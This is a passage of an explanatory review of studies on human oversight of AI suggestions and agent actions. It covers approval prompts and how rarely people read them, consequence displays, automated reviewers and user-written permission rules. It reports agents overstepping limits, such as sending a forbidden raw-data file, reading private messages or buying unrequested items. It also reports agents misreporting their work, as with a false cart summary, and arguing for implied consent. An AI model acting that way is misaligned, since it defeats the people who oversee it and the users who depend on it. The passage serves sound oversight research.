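| Written reasons | Far fewer | About the same | More than twice as long |
| Dissenting model | Fewer | Probably fewer | A second explanation to read |
| Evidence only, word puzzles | None to accept, accuracy unchanged | None to accept, accuracy unchanged | Two thirds longer |
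| Information only, vehicles | None to accept, accuracy slightly lower | None to accept, accuracy slightly lower | About a second longer, same workload |
| Display adapted to trust | Fewer when trust is high | More when trust is low | A trust rating after every problem |
| GPT-4 assistant | More | No clear change | Nearly three times as long |

The dissenting model is the clearest example of a design that reduced overreliance mainly by making people reject more suggestions, both right and wrong. Cognitive forcing also increased rejections of both, but by about 16 percentage points for wrong suggestions and only about 5 for right ones. Written reasons and the display adapted to trust are the two designs with good evidence of improving people's judgment.

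Whether requiring written reasons is worth the time depends on how often the AI is wrong. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 without. With four of the eight suggestions flawed, the requirement added about three minutes and prevented each student from accepting about one flawed suggestion. If only 5% of suggestions were flawed and the effect stayed the same, preventing each error would take about half an hour.

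Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most effective forcing designs for the few cases where they would substantially improve the decision. Designers could try to identify those cases by flagging suggestions on which two models disagree. If 40% of the suggestions flagged this way were wrong, asking for written reasons only on flagged suggestions would take about four minutes per prevented error.

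## What should a person see before approving an AI agent's action?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using software tools to read files, run commands or send messages. Many agents ask a person for approval before a step that could do harm. The evidence so far suggests that the person should see the exact action, the earlier events that determine that action's effect, and the limits the person originally set. But this takes time to read, and many people approve requests without reading them closely.

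A moderator judging a hotel review has the review on the screen, but a person approving an agent's action usually sees only a description of the next step, and the facts needed to judge it may come from many steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved this recipient, the agent has permission to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. But the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows, which the user said it must not send.

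A one-sentence rationale could make an agent's request to share a file more persuasive without making it safer. "The auditor needs this file to finish the review" might be true, but the person approving the request can't learn from it what the file contains.

### How closely do people read the prompts?

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* by Anthropic, which makes the agent. A newer Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are routine, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. If 1% of commands were dangerous, someone could approve 97% of all prompts and still stop every dangerous one.

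The newer article also describes a more direct test, in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. If they also rejected 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 and their criterion (c) was about 1.5, meaning they needed very strong evidence before they rejected a command.

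Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition may have dulled their attention, although the people who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, so a better explanation would have helped only if people had read it.

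Developers' own accounts are only slightly more flattering. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (answers could overlap). A third said they had become less careful over time.

Most respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). That is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it wouldn't help with the invoice file, because the user expects the agent to send something to the auditor and so has no reason to look closely.

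*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest. A code reviewer examines a finished change and can return to it later, but someone approving an action has to predict an effect that may never show up in the code.

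Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, these are self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

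### Four displays for the same requests

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of including more of the relevant facts in the prompt. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20. Each person approved or denied 12 requests, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were legitimate, and half broke a restriction the user had set.

- The first group saw a short description of the action.
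- The second saw the exact details, such as the tool, the file and the recipient.
- The third also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier events in time order.
- The fourth saw the same facts as the third, but with a statement of the action's consequences and links to the events that supported it.

In the invoice case, the statement began "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and added that the agent would send that file to the auditor. It appeared just above the decision buttons, with the user's restriction quoted at the top of the screen. It didn't call the action a violation, so people had to compare the statement with the restriction themselves. The values of d′ and c are rough estimates from the group averages.

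| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | c | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.76 | 16.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 |
| Linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 |

Between the first display and the last, people became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, but also more willing to reject both. Adding information accounted for 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points by which unsafe approvals fell. People also answered more questions about what was going on correctly, 81.7% compared with 57.1%.

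Rearranging the log into a statement of consequences may reduce unsafe approvals, but the evidence is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower than with the full log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People also decided about five seconds faster. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and Hossain and colleagues hadn't preregistered the analysis, so even the clearer results need repeating.

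The value of a fuller explanation also depends on how many requests are unsafe, and half of those tested were. If only 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests were unsafe and people approved requests at the rates in the table, replacing the short description with linked consequences would stop about three more unsafe actions. It would also cause about 58 more needless rejections and add more than four and a half hours of reading. That could be worthwhile for payments or confidential files, but hardly for every command a coding agent runs. The rates would probably change too, because people who rarely see an unsafe request are likely to read less and reject less.

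The linked statement made no difference for the requests that were hardest to trace. When the violation depended on a connection running through several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the full log or the linked statement. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed for these cases. They propose a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead, but haven't tested either.

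### Why not let the agent describe what it did?

Hossain and colleagues base the statement of consequences on a separate program's record, deliberately avoiding the simplest method, which would be to ask the agent. The program records each tool the agent uses, the details it supplies, the effects that follow, and which files went into which other files. It never reads the agent's own description of its work. If the agent copies rows from an invoice file into a report, the record links the two, even if the agent calls the report a summary.

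An agent's account may not be faithful, and an agent that has misunderstood a restriction is likely to repeat the misunderstanding when it explains its actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a pizza order in which the agent's text listed three items added to the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

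Anthropic made a similar choice for the automated reviewer that can replace human approval in Claude Code. The reviewer is a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's own text. Anthropic explains that an agent could otherwise argue, for example, that the user had implicitly approved an action. When Anthropic's engineers also showed the reviewer the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The test involved no human reviewers, but arguments for a wrong answer also easily swayed the people in earlier experiments.

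Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that relied on the agent's own account of its work. They asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly, such as how much a family would save with annual passes. One version showed the agent's steps and screenshots. The other added lists of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to the relevant steps. A green tick marked each requirement that the agent assessed as met, even if that assessment was wrong.

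With the new display, people who caught a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Accuracy was 77% instead of 73%, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed. In an earlier round of the same project, people who accepted wrong answers often gave as their reason that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

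Recorded events are safer to rely on than an agent's claims, but a record can be incomplete. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing when evidence is missing, so that people don't mistake a blank for a sign of safety. Their volunteers saw only correct statements, and the researchers say the next experiment should include wrong ones. A confident statement based on a faulty record might mislead people as much as a false explanation does.

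### When the checks pass

Sometimes the operator has to approve finished work rather than a next step, and the display shows evidence that the work is fine. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 people who knew some Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and contained a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't catch, in the other two. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

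People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In the other 43, they handed over faulty code. In 34 of those 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Few of them had skipped checking altogether, as the breakdown of the 71 tasks shows.

| What the person did | Tasks |
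|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but running the supplied example again would not. People had to think of that test themselves, and some asked the agent to check its own code instead.

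People who found the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, and were more often experienced programmers. People did better in the second half of the study (51% fixed, up from 28%), after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out. More of their checks were then aimed at the task's requirements, though they didn't check more often.

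A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect may be much weaker than it looks.

These results suggest that "all checks passed" is a poor message to show on its own. Dissanayake and colleagues propose stating what the checks establish and which requirements are untested. For the billing task, a note that no check included a refund would direct the person to the right test without the system having to detect the error. The proposal is promising because it addresses the largest group of failures in the table, but nobody has tried it in this experiment's setting.

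### Asking less often, or earlier

Designers could send fewer prompts if people stop reading after dozens of them. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used the automated reviewer by default. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

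People can also set rules in advance. To test this, Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things.

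| | Asked about every action | Model filters the requests | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approved when asked about an action beyond the task | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Actions beyond the task carried out | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Both actions involving private data went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the task, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". The study can't show why they approved so much, but perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. People in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

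Filtering didn't make people more selective either. Seven of the ten prompts in the second group concerned actions beyond the task, compared with 7 of 18 in the first, but people in both groups approved these actions about equally often. The prompts described each action in plain language without stating whether the user had asked for it. Not every approval was a mistake, because Yan counted any action outside the instructions as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group approved.

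A designer can also ask for approval earlier, by showing the agent's plan before work begins. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They may read plans more carefully, or they may want something different from what the agent proposed. In interviews for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), six of ten practitioners described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them, or approving them with little scrutiny. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line.

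Felder and colleagues then built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions and decisions separately, so developers can challenge or edit each one. In a comparison study with 16 developers, the tool led them to comment more on what the software should do and how to verify it. They also felt more in control, but took longer. The study didn't measure whether they caught more planted errors.

Even a careful reader can't find a fact that the plan leaves out. One interviewee described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction, which another team had documented deep in its wiki. Agents also often depart from their plans, according to earlier research that Felder and colleagues cite. A user who had approved a plan to send the auditor summary totals would still need to know, when the agent asks to send report.csv, that the file contains the raw rows.
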